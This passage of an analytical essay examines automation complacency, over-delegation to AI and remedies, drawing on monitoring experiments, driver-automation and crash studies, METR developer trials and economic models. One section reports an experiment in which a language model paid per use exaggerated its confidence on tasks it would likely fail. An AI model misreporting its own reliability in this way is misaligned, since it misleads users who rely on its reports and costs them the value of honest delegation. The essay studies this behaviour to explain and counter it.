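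Bainbridge didn't think operators always trust machines too much. She knew of a plant where the night shift switched the process to manual when no managers were present. She also cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

### Experiments on monitoring

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high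 every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants for whom the share was constant were much worse at catching the routine's failures than those for whom it varied.

This study compares automation that performs consistently with automation whose performance changes. Some people in the consistent condition had automation that was consistently poor, so the result doesn't show that better automation makes people less watchful.

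*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. The researchers also tested whether participants would notice a single failure over three sessions. The more reliable the system was, the more participants trusted it and the less well they monitored it. Monitoring also got worse with experience and was poorer when the displays took more thought to read.

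In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023), 73 people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, one miss and one false alarm. The miss was caught by 34% of participants and the false alarm by 67%. A false alarm gives people something to look at, but a miss can look like a period with nothing to find. All participants had the same near-perfect automation, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have caught more errors with a less reliable system.

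Reliability made almost no difference in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), in which 96 people monitored three displays at once, one 70% reliable, one 85% and one 95%. They caught about the same share of failures on each display, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention fairly equally. They did worse when they were busier, and they overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. The study concludes that people monitoring several automated displays tend to trust the system as a whole. People might still monitor less closely if every display were 95% reliable, but this design couldn't test that.

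### Do professionals show the same pattern?

Automation can improve by doing more of the job as well as by failing less often. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend their earlier result from combining 18 studies. When automation did more of the work, people performed better and had less to do while it functioned, but they performed worse and had a poorer grasp of the situation when it failed. Wickens and colleagues compare this pattern to taller trees falling harder.

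They accept that few of the 18 studies involved professionals in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had put licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator and found that with more automation, the crews were no worse at dealing with failures and their awareness of the situation improved.

Wickens and colleagues objected that the automation in this experiment never failed. A valve in the plant got stuck, but the computer system that guided crews through procedures kept working. The critics also thought eight crews per condition might be too few to reveal a difference, and pointed out that the crews reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

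The objection about the valve seems decisive as far as complacency is concerned. An aid that keeps working should help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and the experiment can't show what the crew would do if the aid gave them a wrong instruction. But the exchange leaves the original result with little support from professionals.

### Fewer failures and fewer catches

A lower detection rate doesn't mean that more failures get through. If automation fails f times in 1,000 cases and the operator detects a share d of the failures, the number she doesn't detect is

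f × (1 − d)

In the following example, an update halves the number of failures.

| | Failures per 1,000 cases | Share detected | Undetected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10 | 80% | 2.0 |
| After it, with the same monitoring | 5 | 80% | 1.0 |
| After it, with slightly poorer monitoring | 5 | 70% | 1.5 |
| After it, at the break-even point | 5 | 60% | 2.0 |
| After it, with much poorer monitoring | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |

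In the last row, the update directly removes one undetected failure, but the drop in monitoring adds 1.5. If detection had dropped only to 70%, the update would still have made the system safer, but a study reporting only detection rates would have recorded a decline in both cases.

Improving the automation is riskiest when the operator was already good at monitoring it. The operator in this example used to let two failures through. If the new automation fails fewer than two times in 1,000, she can't do worse than before, even if she stops watching. But an operator who used to catch 99% of ten failures let through only 0.1, so the automation would have to fail 100 times less often before she could stop watching without doing worse.

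The same calculation applies to the experiments. Foroughi and colleagues' participants overlooked the single miss 66% of the time, so on average 0.66 misses got through per session. If the system had made two misses per session, fewer would have got through only if people caught more than 67% of them. With ten misses, they would have had to catch more than 93%. In the experiment with three displays, the best display failed a sixth as often as the worst, and because people detected failures at about the same rate on both, about a sixth as many got through.

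Caught failures can also do some harm, for instance if a driver has to brake sharply. Suppose each does a tenth as much harm as an undetected one. Before the update, total harm is 2 + 8 × 0.1 = 2.8. After it, with detection at 50%, more failures go undetected, but total harm falls slightly, to 2.5 + 2.5 × 0.1 = 2.75.

If people trust a system as a whole, improving only part of it could also leave them worse off. Suppose an operator watches three displays that each fail ten times in 1,000 cases, and she catches 80% of the failures, so six get through. An update then makes one display perfect. If this leads her to relax everywhere and catch only 65% of the failures on the other two, seven get through, one more than before, even though no display got worse. This example is speculative because the experiment with three displays compared them without upgrading any.

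### Why people miss failures

In Parasuraman and colleagues' 1993 experiments, people missed failures mainly because they were busy with other tasks. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how the automation's reliability varied. They detected failures less often when they also had to steer and manage fuel. This suggests that dull displays alone had not made them inattentive, at least over sessions of this length.

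People's thoughts can also drift from the task. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested 16 volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA to see whether this happens more when automation is reliable. The researchers expected it to, but found that mind wandering didn't depend on reliability. With so few people, they could have missed a moderate effect.

Operators may also see too few failures to learn how often the automation fails, just as users learn little about a strong language model from a few answers. If the automation fails in ten of every 1,000 cases, an operator who watches 100 cases has a 37% chance of seeing no failure. If it fails in five of every 1,000, the chance is 61%.

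Overlooked failures make the problem worse because they look like successes. Foroughi and colleagues found that trust fell among participants who noticed the failures and rose among those who didn't. The participants who missed the failures most needed to become more careful, but the automation's record seemed to them to justify relaxing.

A decline in reliability is just as hard to notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* examines how long people take to report one. Its 60 participants used aids that started out 75% or 90% reliable, and some of the aids got slightly worse without warning. Even a careful participant would have little evidence of a drop from 90% to 85%, because the expected number of errors in the next 20 cases would rise only from two to three, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

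The third possible reason is that people trust the automation too much. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, found that operators who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and who used it more, were worse monitors. This doesn't establish that they trusted it too much, since a more reliable system deserves more trust. Some of the older evidence on trust has also failed to replicate. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, studied when people intervene in a simulated industrial process. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with a simulated pasteurising plant, and their data didn't follow the original patterns.

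People may even monitor automation less because they understand it better. *Understanding Is Key* observed railway signallers using automation in their ordinary work. Those who intervened less differed from the others mainly in understanding the automation better, and its reliability mattered less than laboratory studies had suggested. The signallers who intervened less also had more faith in the automation, so the study can't rule out complacency. But an expert who knows which trains the automation handles well has good reason not to intervene with those trains.

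To tell excessive trust from justified trust, researchers would need to ask operators how many failures they expect and compare the answers with the true number. They could also tell some operators the true number and see whether monitoring improves. If it didn't, misperception would be an unlikely cause of poor monitoring.

### When watching less makes sense

Like a recruiter with a better algorithm, an operator may be right to check less when failures become rarer.

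In the following illustration, the operator loses 1 unit for each failure she misses, and detecting a share d of the failures takes attention worth 6.25 × d² units per 1,000 cases. If she expects f failures per 1,000 cases, she minimizes her total expected loss by choosing d = f/12.5.

| Actual failures per 1,000 cases | Failures she expects | Share detected | Undetected failures | Total cost, including attention |
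|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 80% | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 40% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 16% | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 9 | 72% | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| 9 | 2 | 16% | 7.6 | 7.7 |

When the automation's failures fall from ten to five and the operator knows it, she misses more of them than before, but she is better off because she saves so much attention. If she thinks there are only two, she watches too little, and her total loss from missed failures and attention is 4.4 instead of 4.0. She is still better off than before the update. She ends up worse off if failures fall only from ten to nine and she believes they have fallen to two.

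Here the operator suffers all the harm from a failure, but a driver who uses her freed attention to read messages also endangers other people on the road.

### Drivers who still have to watch the road

Partial driving automation steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching and remains responsible. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 28% of new vehicles worldwide had such a system in 2024.

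Drivers tend to trust automation more as they use it, and they don't always lose that trust when something goes wrong. In earlier research that Nkusi and colleagues review, 15 drivers tried a simpler assistance system on ten drives, and their trust settled only on the fifth. In another study, 49 people used more advanced automation over five days, and their trust rose even after an emergency in which they had to take over. In four-week motorway trials of systems from 2017, drivers became increasingly likely to be distracted or to take their hands off the wheel.

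Trust also appears to affect where drivers look. Among the 34 participants in *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025), those who trusted the automation more looked longer and more often at displays inside the car. But Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on attention as mixed. Some studies found that drivers glanced away from the road much more when the automation was on.

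Nkusi and colleagues' experiments come closest to comparing a more capable system with a less capable one. They had 45 people drive the same 25-minute city route in a simulator five times, with a day or two between drives. Participants had a tablet with a quiz and videos within reach. The researchers asked them to make the journey as comfortable as possible while remembering that they had to monitor the system.

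In the first study, the automation handled the whole route. In the second, it sometimes reached its limits, sounded a warning and handed back control four seconds later. The researchers had thought these handovers might teach drivers that the system wasn't perfect, or might lead them to stop watching because they expected a warning whenever it needed help. In both studies, the system eventually failed without warning while the display still showed it as active.

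Drivers who had experienced the handovers had better-calibrated trust, kept monitoring and intervened better. The more capable system therefore left its drivers less prepared for a failure. But the two groups took part in separate studies, so other differences between them may have contributed. The researchers also staged the failure, so the result shows how drivers respond when the system fails but not whether they would miss more failures overall, since a system that handles more of the route may also fail less often.

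Dangerous reactions to the failures were common enough to alarm Nkusi and colleagues, even though the car tracked the drivers' eyes. It warned drivers who looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds out of 30. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 70 metres in five seconds.

### What crash records show

If partial automation prevented many crashes, the effect should show up in insurance data. In an early report, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI, 2019), an American research body that analyses insurance claims, said that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes and reducing losses, though the institute couldn't yet explain how.

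Later research was less favourable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024) found little evidence that partial automation in BMW and Nissan cars prevented crashes, and its president compared the technology to power windows and heated seats. *Convenience or safety system?* compared Nissan Rogues that had ProPILOT Assist with Rogues that had only automatic emergency braking. The cars with ProPILOT Assist had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile driven on motorways and similar roads. But the difference was larger, at 43%, on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use the system.

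Something other than the system must explain at least part of this. The cars with ProPILOT Assist generally had better headlights, for example, and different people may have bought them. If such differences had the same effect on motorways as on slow roads, and the system had no effect, the cars' rear-end crash rate on motorways would have been 57% of the other cars' rate. It was 74%, which is about 30% higher. Headlights and careful drivers may make more difference on slow roads than on fast ones, so this doesn't show that the system causes crashes. But it does make the 26% figure weak evidence that the system prevents them.

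The Cars.com article *IIHS study says partial automation may not prevent crashes* reports that the cars were also between five and 11 years old, and that HLDI accepts that newer systems may be more effective.

Complacency could explain why the crash comparison found no clear benefit. The system might prevent some crashes while inattentive drivers cause about as many others. It might also have little effect on either kind of crash. The comparison can't distinguish these possibilities because its data include each car's equipment but not whether the system was on or the driver was watching.

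None of these experiments or crash studies shows that improving the automation increased total harm. Bailey and Scerbo show that monitoring gets worse as reliability rises, Nkusi and colleagues show that drivers respond worse after using a more capable system, and the insurers find no convincing change in crashes. A study could test for such harm by following the same drivers before and after an upgrade and counting both how often the system failed and how often the drivers caught the failures.

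### Taking the monitor away

A passenger in a driverless taxi isn't expected to watch the road, so she can't undo an improvement in the car's reliability by watching less. If nobody else monitors the car either, all its failures go undetected, so halving the failures halves the number that go undetected.

Removing the human driver is the difficult step, though poor human monitoring makes it easier to justify. In the earlier example, the driver caught eight of ten failures, so the automation has to fail fewer than two times in 1,000 before the car is safer without her. If she had caught only 34%, the rate at which Foroughi and colleagues' participants caught the single miss, 6.6 of the ten failures would have got through, and the automation would need to improve by only about a third.

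It also makes the record of a supervised car hard to interpret. If there are two uncaught failures in 1,000 cases, the automation may have failed ten times with a driver who caught eight of the failures, or four times with a driver who caught two. Without a driver, all ten or all four failures would have gone uncaught.

In 1983, Bainbridge recognised the limits of using people as a backup for automation. She wrote that if a failure can unfold within seconds, the response must be automatic, and that if this isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process shouldn't be built. Where stopping is simple and cheap, she recommended that the machine shut itself down. A driverless car can often stop safely on a quiet street, but stopping in a motorway lane can cause a crash.

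## Whether experience and design can prevent the harm

A user who over-delegates is worse off each time the AI does worse than she would have done, but she may not notice, because she can't tell from many of the results whether she would have done better herself. Her mistake should still be easier to correct than the opposite one, because she keeps getting results, while someone who underrates an AI and never uses it learns nothing about it.

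### Errors that stay out of sight

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a person who supervises a machine in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. She finds out whether the machine was right only if she acts, since a biopsy that isn't performed gives no result.

In their model, such a supervisor may stay undecided forever, regularly overruling the machine without concluding that it is worse than she is. She may also wrongly conclude that it is better. ESMT Berlin, the business school where both are professors, points out that people who keep overriding a good machine therefore don't necessarily distrust machines in general. They may never learn from their work how good it is.

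An update can make this problem worse. In the following example, 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and the doctor performs a biopsy whenever the machine recommends one.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 90 | 70 |
| Needless biopsies | 60 | 10 |
| Cancers missed | 10 | 30 |
| Right recommendations in 1,000 | 930 | 960 |
| Share of biopsies that find cancer | 60% | 88% |

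The new version is more accurate than the old one but misses three times as many cancers. Patients are worse off with it if missing a cancer is more than two and a half times as bad as a needless biopsy. The biopsies make it look like a great improvement, but some of the patients whose cancers it missed will come back ill, perhaps after the next update.

### How quickly beliefs change

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy differed between tasks but stayed the same within each. Delegation depended mainly on how accurate people believed the AI was, so it also depended on how quickly they corrected those beliefs.

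Participants corrected their estimates slowly. Within a task, they moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing evidence, implies. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. If a participant's final estimate for one task was 10 points higher, her first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

Biswas and colleagues say that a rational user would judge the AI afresh on each task. That seems too strict, since good performance on one task can be a reason to expect more on another. Raising expectations in this way does harm when the AI's abilities are less closely connected than the user assumes.

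A user who revises her estimate of an AI's reliability half as much as she should after each task can take much more than twice as long to correct it. Suppose she believes the AI is right 90% of the time, and is as sure of this as if she had already watched it do ten tasks. It is actually right 60% of the time, and she should delegate only if its success rate is above 70%. If she followed Bayes' rule, her estimate would typically fall below 70% after 20 tasks. If each revision is half as large as it should be, she needs about 80, because later tasks shift her estimate less than earlier ones. At two tasks a week, that takes nine months, and the provider may well have replaced the model by then.

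People delegate better when results are quick and public. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI agents built on now-old models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, an agent could answer for its team without asking, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of a game. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on, and they captured 79% of the gain possible if they had known every result in advance.

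In another part, the players saw the agents' suggestions before answering, and their share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% as the tournament went on. Still, 73% of the decisions to mute an agent came after the best moment. That moment is visible only in hindsight, though, and a team that waits for an agent to make a few mistakes before muting it may be acting sensibly.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

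Even an expert who has just finished a series of tasks can be wrong about whether AI helped. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

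AI increased the developers' working time by 19%. They had forecast a 24% reduction, and afterwards they still believed there had been a 20% reduction. Experience had corrected only 4 of the 43 percentage points of error in their forecast. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

A likely reason is that a developer does each task only once. If a task takes her 143 minutes with AI, she can't tell that it would have taken 120 minutes without it.

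The developers could choose not to use the AI even when it was allowed. Some may have found the work less tiring with AI and been happy to take longer, so the slowdown doesn't prove that their welfare fell. But their false belief prevented them from weighing the saved effort against the lost time. The trial also compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't show what happens when an AI improves.

The slowdown found in the first trial no longer appears in METR's more recent central estimates. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced working time by 18%, with a plausible range from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47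 new developers, the estimate is a 4% reduction, with a range from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR trusts neither figure. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and others refused to take part at all. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

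METR concludes that the true gain is probably larger than its estimates. That is likely, but developers held back the tasks on which they *expected* AI to help most, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be very wrong.

When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR thinks people who judge AI by its speed overrate it, because AI leads them to take on tasks that weren't worth doing. Suppose an analyst uses AI to build a dashboard in two hours instead of six. She has worked three times as fast, but if the dashboard is worth only an hour of her time, she has lost an hour.

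METR doubts the largest reported gains. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gain.

Other evidence is mixed. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes surveys by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. METR's respondents, by contrast, thought their gains had grown over a similar period. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from the amount of code Anthropic produces that coding agents more than double its researchers' output. His calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree.

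A newer pilot comes closer to testing what happens when an AI improves. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the better AI helped. But participants could check any speedup by timing the script, which left little room for misplaced trust.

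It remains unclear whether developers still overestimate their gains from AI. As of May 2026, METR knew of no study other than its 2025 trial that had both asked people how much AI helped them and measured the effect by experiment.

### When accurate learning leads to a loss

Learning how good an AI is can also do harm if the user relies on it so much that she stops practising. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner with skill s who delegates a share p of her tasks to an AI with skill a. Skill runs from 0 to 1, and the expected loss on a task is (1 − skill)². Over time,

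- s changes at the rate s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δ·p·s]
- p changes at the rate κ·p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

The learner gains skill from tasks she does herself and loses skill when she delegates, and Δ (delta) is the strength of that loss. She delegates more whenever the AI is currently better than she is, and κ (kappa) determines how quickly her delegation increases.

Suppose she starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 10% of her tasks, with Δ = 2 and κ = 3. If the AI's skill is 0.5, she soon overtakes it, delegates less and less, and eventually masters the work. If the AI's skill is 0.8, it stays ahead of her, so she keeps delegating more. Her skill rises to a little over one half and then declines towards zero. In the long run, her loss per task is 0.04, the same as the AI's, whereas with the weaker AI it would have fallen to zero.

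She is always right about which of them is better. Her mistake is ignoring how delegating now will affect her skill later, and better information about the AI wouldn't correct it. The better AI gives her better results at first, so whether she loses overall depends on how long she needs the skill and how much she values those early results.

*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) suggests that people check an AI more after seeing it make a mistake, and that checking teaches them to judge for themselves. An assistant that is always right may therefore teach them less than one that sometimes errs, even if it explains every answer correctly. This prediction still needs testing.

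### Telling users how good the AI is

If experience doesn't correct a user's false belief, the provider could publish the AI's true performance. In the models of over-delegation, this would remove the harm as long as users believed the figures and could apply them to their own tasks.

METR's survey hints that information can change beliefs. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR weakly favors the view that this knowledge made their estimates more accurate, but the staff may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well.

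Dell'Acqua's recruiters kept overriding an algorithm even after he truthfully told them that it was almost never wrong. In He and colleagues' model, correcting only one of a user's two false beliefs can leave the user worse off.

An accurate average success rate can also be of little use. The earlier user values a successful task at 10 and her own effort at 4, and the AI charges 1, so she should delegate when its chance of success is above 70%. Suppose it succeeds on 95% of her grammar tasks and 50% of her travel plans, and she has equally many of each. If she knows only the average, 72.5%, she delegates everything and gets 6.25 per task, which is 0.25 more than the 6 she gets alone. If she knows both rates, she does the travel plans herself and averages 7.25 per task, so her gain from using the AI is five times as large.

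### Changing what the AI shows

A designer can also change the advice users see without trying to change their beliefs. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2023) propose giving advice only where it is likely to help. In their experiment, people made better decisions with such advice than when an algorithm advised them every time.

To choose those moments, the system has to recognise when the person is wrong and the AI is right. Gor and colleagues' tournament suggests this can be difficult. When players and AI disagreed, which is when advice can change the outcome, choosing between their answers by the AI's stated confidence worked about as well as chance.

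Agreement from an AI can also do harm. When players started with a wrong answer and one of their two AI partners agreed with it while the other gave the correct answer, the players failed to switch 64.5% of the time. Hiding the agreeing partner's answer would have helped, but the system would first have to identify that answer as wrong. Better explanations may be more practical, since players gave up wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues in the question.

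Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose showing users coarser signals suited to their biases. This can work because a user who misreads exact figures may still respond correctly to a well-chosen category.

Suppose the same user has three equally common kinds of task, on which the AI succeeds 10%, 60% and 90% of the time. She reads every success rate as halfway between the stated figure and 100%. She therefore reads 60% as 80%, which is above her threshold of 70%, and delegates those tasks when she would do better to keep them. If the provider instead groups the first two kinds and reports their combined success rate of 35%, she reads it as 67.5% and keeps both kinds, as a well-informed user would.

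Then an update raises the AI's success rate on the hardest tasks from 10% to 30%. The average for the lower category rises to 45%, but she believes it is 72.5%, so she delegates everything.

| Her average result | With exact figures | With two categories |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 6.33 | 6.67 |
| After the update | 6.33 | 5.00 |

The AI is at least as good as before on every task, but with two categories she now gets less than the 6 she would get alone. Categories that protect users with one version can therefore mislead them about the next, so the provider would have to redraw the categories with every update. It would also need to know each user's bias, because a user who reads figures too pessimistically needs different categories.

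### A rule for delegating under uncertainty

Herrmann and colleagues propose a better rule for users who are unsure about an AI's values and abilities. Such a user would compare the average result she expects from her own choices, over the problems she is likely to face, with the average result she expects from the AI's choices, over the problems it is likely to face. The problems may differ, because a more capable AI can get into situations that she never would.

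For example, suppose a user averages 6 on ordinary deals when she negotiates for herself. If an AI negotiator would earn her 8 on nine deals out of ten and lose her 20 on the tenth, she should expect an average of only 5.2 from delegating. An average over the ordinary deals alone would leave out that loss.

The rule can favour delegation even when the user disagrees with the AI. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a user thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and is about to be offered a bet on it. An AI will estimate the chance at either 60% or 40%. She is convinced that the AI is far too cautious, and that rain is certain if its estimate is 60% and impossible if it is 40%.

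If the bet costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if it rains, she expects to gain nothing from choosing alone. The AI accepts only when its estimate is 60%, so she expects to gain 25 cents from delegating. If the bet costs 90 cents, the AI always declines, which is no worse than what she would do alone. She should therefore delegate before she knows the price. In this case, though, consulting the AI is better than delegating to it, because if she could see its estimate and decide for herself, she would also take the 90-cent bet whenever the estimate was 60%, and would expect to gain another 5 cents.

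The rule's weakness is that it takes the user's beliefs as given. It helps someone who knows she is uncertain. The earlier donor, for example, would have kept the decisions for herself if she had allowed for a small chance that the AI's bias was much larger than she thought. But a user who is confident and wrong can follow the rule perfectly and still delegate too much.

### Confidence reports from an AI that earns a fee

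Arghal and colleagues show why users who can't judge an AI themselves also can't rely on its own estimate of whether it will succeed if the AI earns a fee each time somebody uses it.

Suppose a user believes that an AI always reports its confidence honestly. If it reports high confidence and then fails, she blames bad luck. The AI can therefore exaggerate without losing her trust, so honest reporting doesn't last. The threat of losing future fees limits exaggeration only if failure would damage the AI's reputation, so an AI that she trusts enough to forgive can exaggerate on every hard task. If it admits that a task is hard, she does the task herself and never learns how the AI would have done.

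The language model in the experiment exaggerated its confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It almost never understated its confidence on the tasks it would probably complete, reporting high confidence on 98% of them. On real mathematics questions, it was right 73% of the time and reported an average confidence of 82% when simply asked how confident it was. When it stood to earn a fee, the gap between confidence and accuracy nearly doubled, from 10 points to 19. Its reports also became less informative. Of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, 87% were right without the fee and 74% with it.

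This example shows why knowing about the exaggeration helps so little. As before, a successful task is worth 10, the user's effort is valued at 4 and the AI's fee is 1. Half the tasks are easy for the AI and half are hard, and it succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. If the AI reports honestly, the user delegates only the easy tasks and averages 7, compared with 6 without an AI.

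Now suppose the AI reports high confidence on every easy task and on 56% of the hard ones. A naive user, who takes these reports at face value, averages 5.88. A sophisticated user knows how the AI exaggerates and works out that a high-confidence report means only a 68% chance of success. She needs 70% to delegate, so she stops delegating and gets 6. The exaggeration lowers the naive user's average by 1.12, and understanding it would raise that average by only 0.12, because nobody can tell from the reports which tasks are easy.

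Arghal and colleagues quantify this split for the behaviour they measured. A naive user loses 68% of what she could have gained from an honest AI, and even a perfectly sophisticated user could not avoid 71% of that loss. Full knowledge of the AI's behaviour would therefore raise the share of the gains she keeps from 32% to only about 52%.

A naive user does worse with the AI than without it if too few of her tasks are ones it can do. In the illustration, this happens when fewer than about 53% of her tasks are easy. If 70% are easy, she averages 6.73, which is better than the 6 that a sceptic would get if he knew about the exaggeration but thought only 40% of tasks were easy, because he would ignore every high report.

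Arghal and colleagues find the same two reversals when every AI agent exaggerates and agents differ in ability, with able agents meeting easy tasks more often. The naive user is worse off than with no agent if fewer than 64% of agents are able. If more than 73% are able, she does better than a sophisticated user whose beliefs about agents are wrong. The 73% figure is an average over many possible beliefs, some very pessimistic, so a sophisticated user who is only mildly mistaken might still do better than a naive one. Even if every agent were able, the naive user would lose 36% of the potential gains.

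Arghal and colleagues used formulas to represent users, and their instructions gave the model an incentive to exaggerate by telling it how it would earn its fee. A provider that charges a flat subscription has less reason to exaggerate on each task, although the researchers suspect that training on human approval can unintentionally create a similar incentive.

Paying the AI only for successes wouldn't make it honest, because even a 30% chance of a fee is better than none. The AI would also have to pay a penalty when it fails. In the illustration, a penalty of about 2.3 times the fee would make exaggeration unprofitable on any task with less than a 70% chance of success, which is the user's own threshold.

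### Should a provider hold back an improvement?

If none of these remedies works well enough, a provider could decide not to release a better AI because some users would misuse it. The argument for withholding it is that these users can't protect themselves. Making the new version optional doesn't help users who overrate it, because they are the ones who will choose it.

A provider also need not hold back better-aligned versions for ever. In the example based on He and colleagues' model, a user who foresaw half of the AI's bias was worse off than with no AI only while the bias was between about 0.91 and 2. A provider whose current version has a bias of 2.1 could skip the versions in between and release one with a bias of 0.9.

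But everyone else would have to wait for the newer model too. If METR's pilot is any guide, people doing that kind of work would spend eight hours on what the newer model would let them do in 4.4. Waiting would even prolong the losses of some users with false beliefs, because those who already delegate too much to the old version would gain from a better one. Users might also switch to a competitor's AI and overrate that instead.

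In the earlier example with different kinds of user, an update helped 79% of users and harmed 9%. Releasing it raises total welfare unless the average loss is almost nine times the average gain. A badly chosen donation is unlikely to cause a loss that large, but a missed cancer could.

The case for waiting is therefore strongest when failures are severe and irreversible and fall on people who didn't choose the AI, and when a much better version is coming soon. In most other cases, the provider has milder options. It can keep the old version available or block the new one from the tasks on which users misjudge it most. If the problem is new errors, it can also use compatible training.

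### Who gains from correcting beliefs

Providers have a financial reason to correct users who underrate an AI, because those users will then use it more, but not users who overrate it, who will then use it less. In the example based on He and colleagues' model, a user who foresaw half of a bias of 1.9 delegated 55% of her decisions, while a correctly informed user delegated none. A provider that charged for each decision would lose all its income from the first user by telling her the truth. It might still do so to protect its reputation, but Arghal and colleagues' results suggest that concern for reputation does little to restrain providers when users excuse failures as bad luck.

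Employers have more to gain from accurate estimates of an AI's abilities, because they pay for work that fails. They may also see more of the damage. InfoQ reports that Atlassian's engineering leaders said they spent more time than developers did managing and correcting AI output. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers how much AI helps, because their estimates may be less biased than those of the people who use it. But an employer can profit when workers underestimate an AI, so employers don't always have reason to want accurate estimates either.

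The user would gain the most from a correction but may be the least likely to look for one, since she doesn't know she needs it. METR had to pay developers $150 an hour to take part in the trial that revealed their error. It expects such trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because doing the same work without AI will take more effort by comparison.
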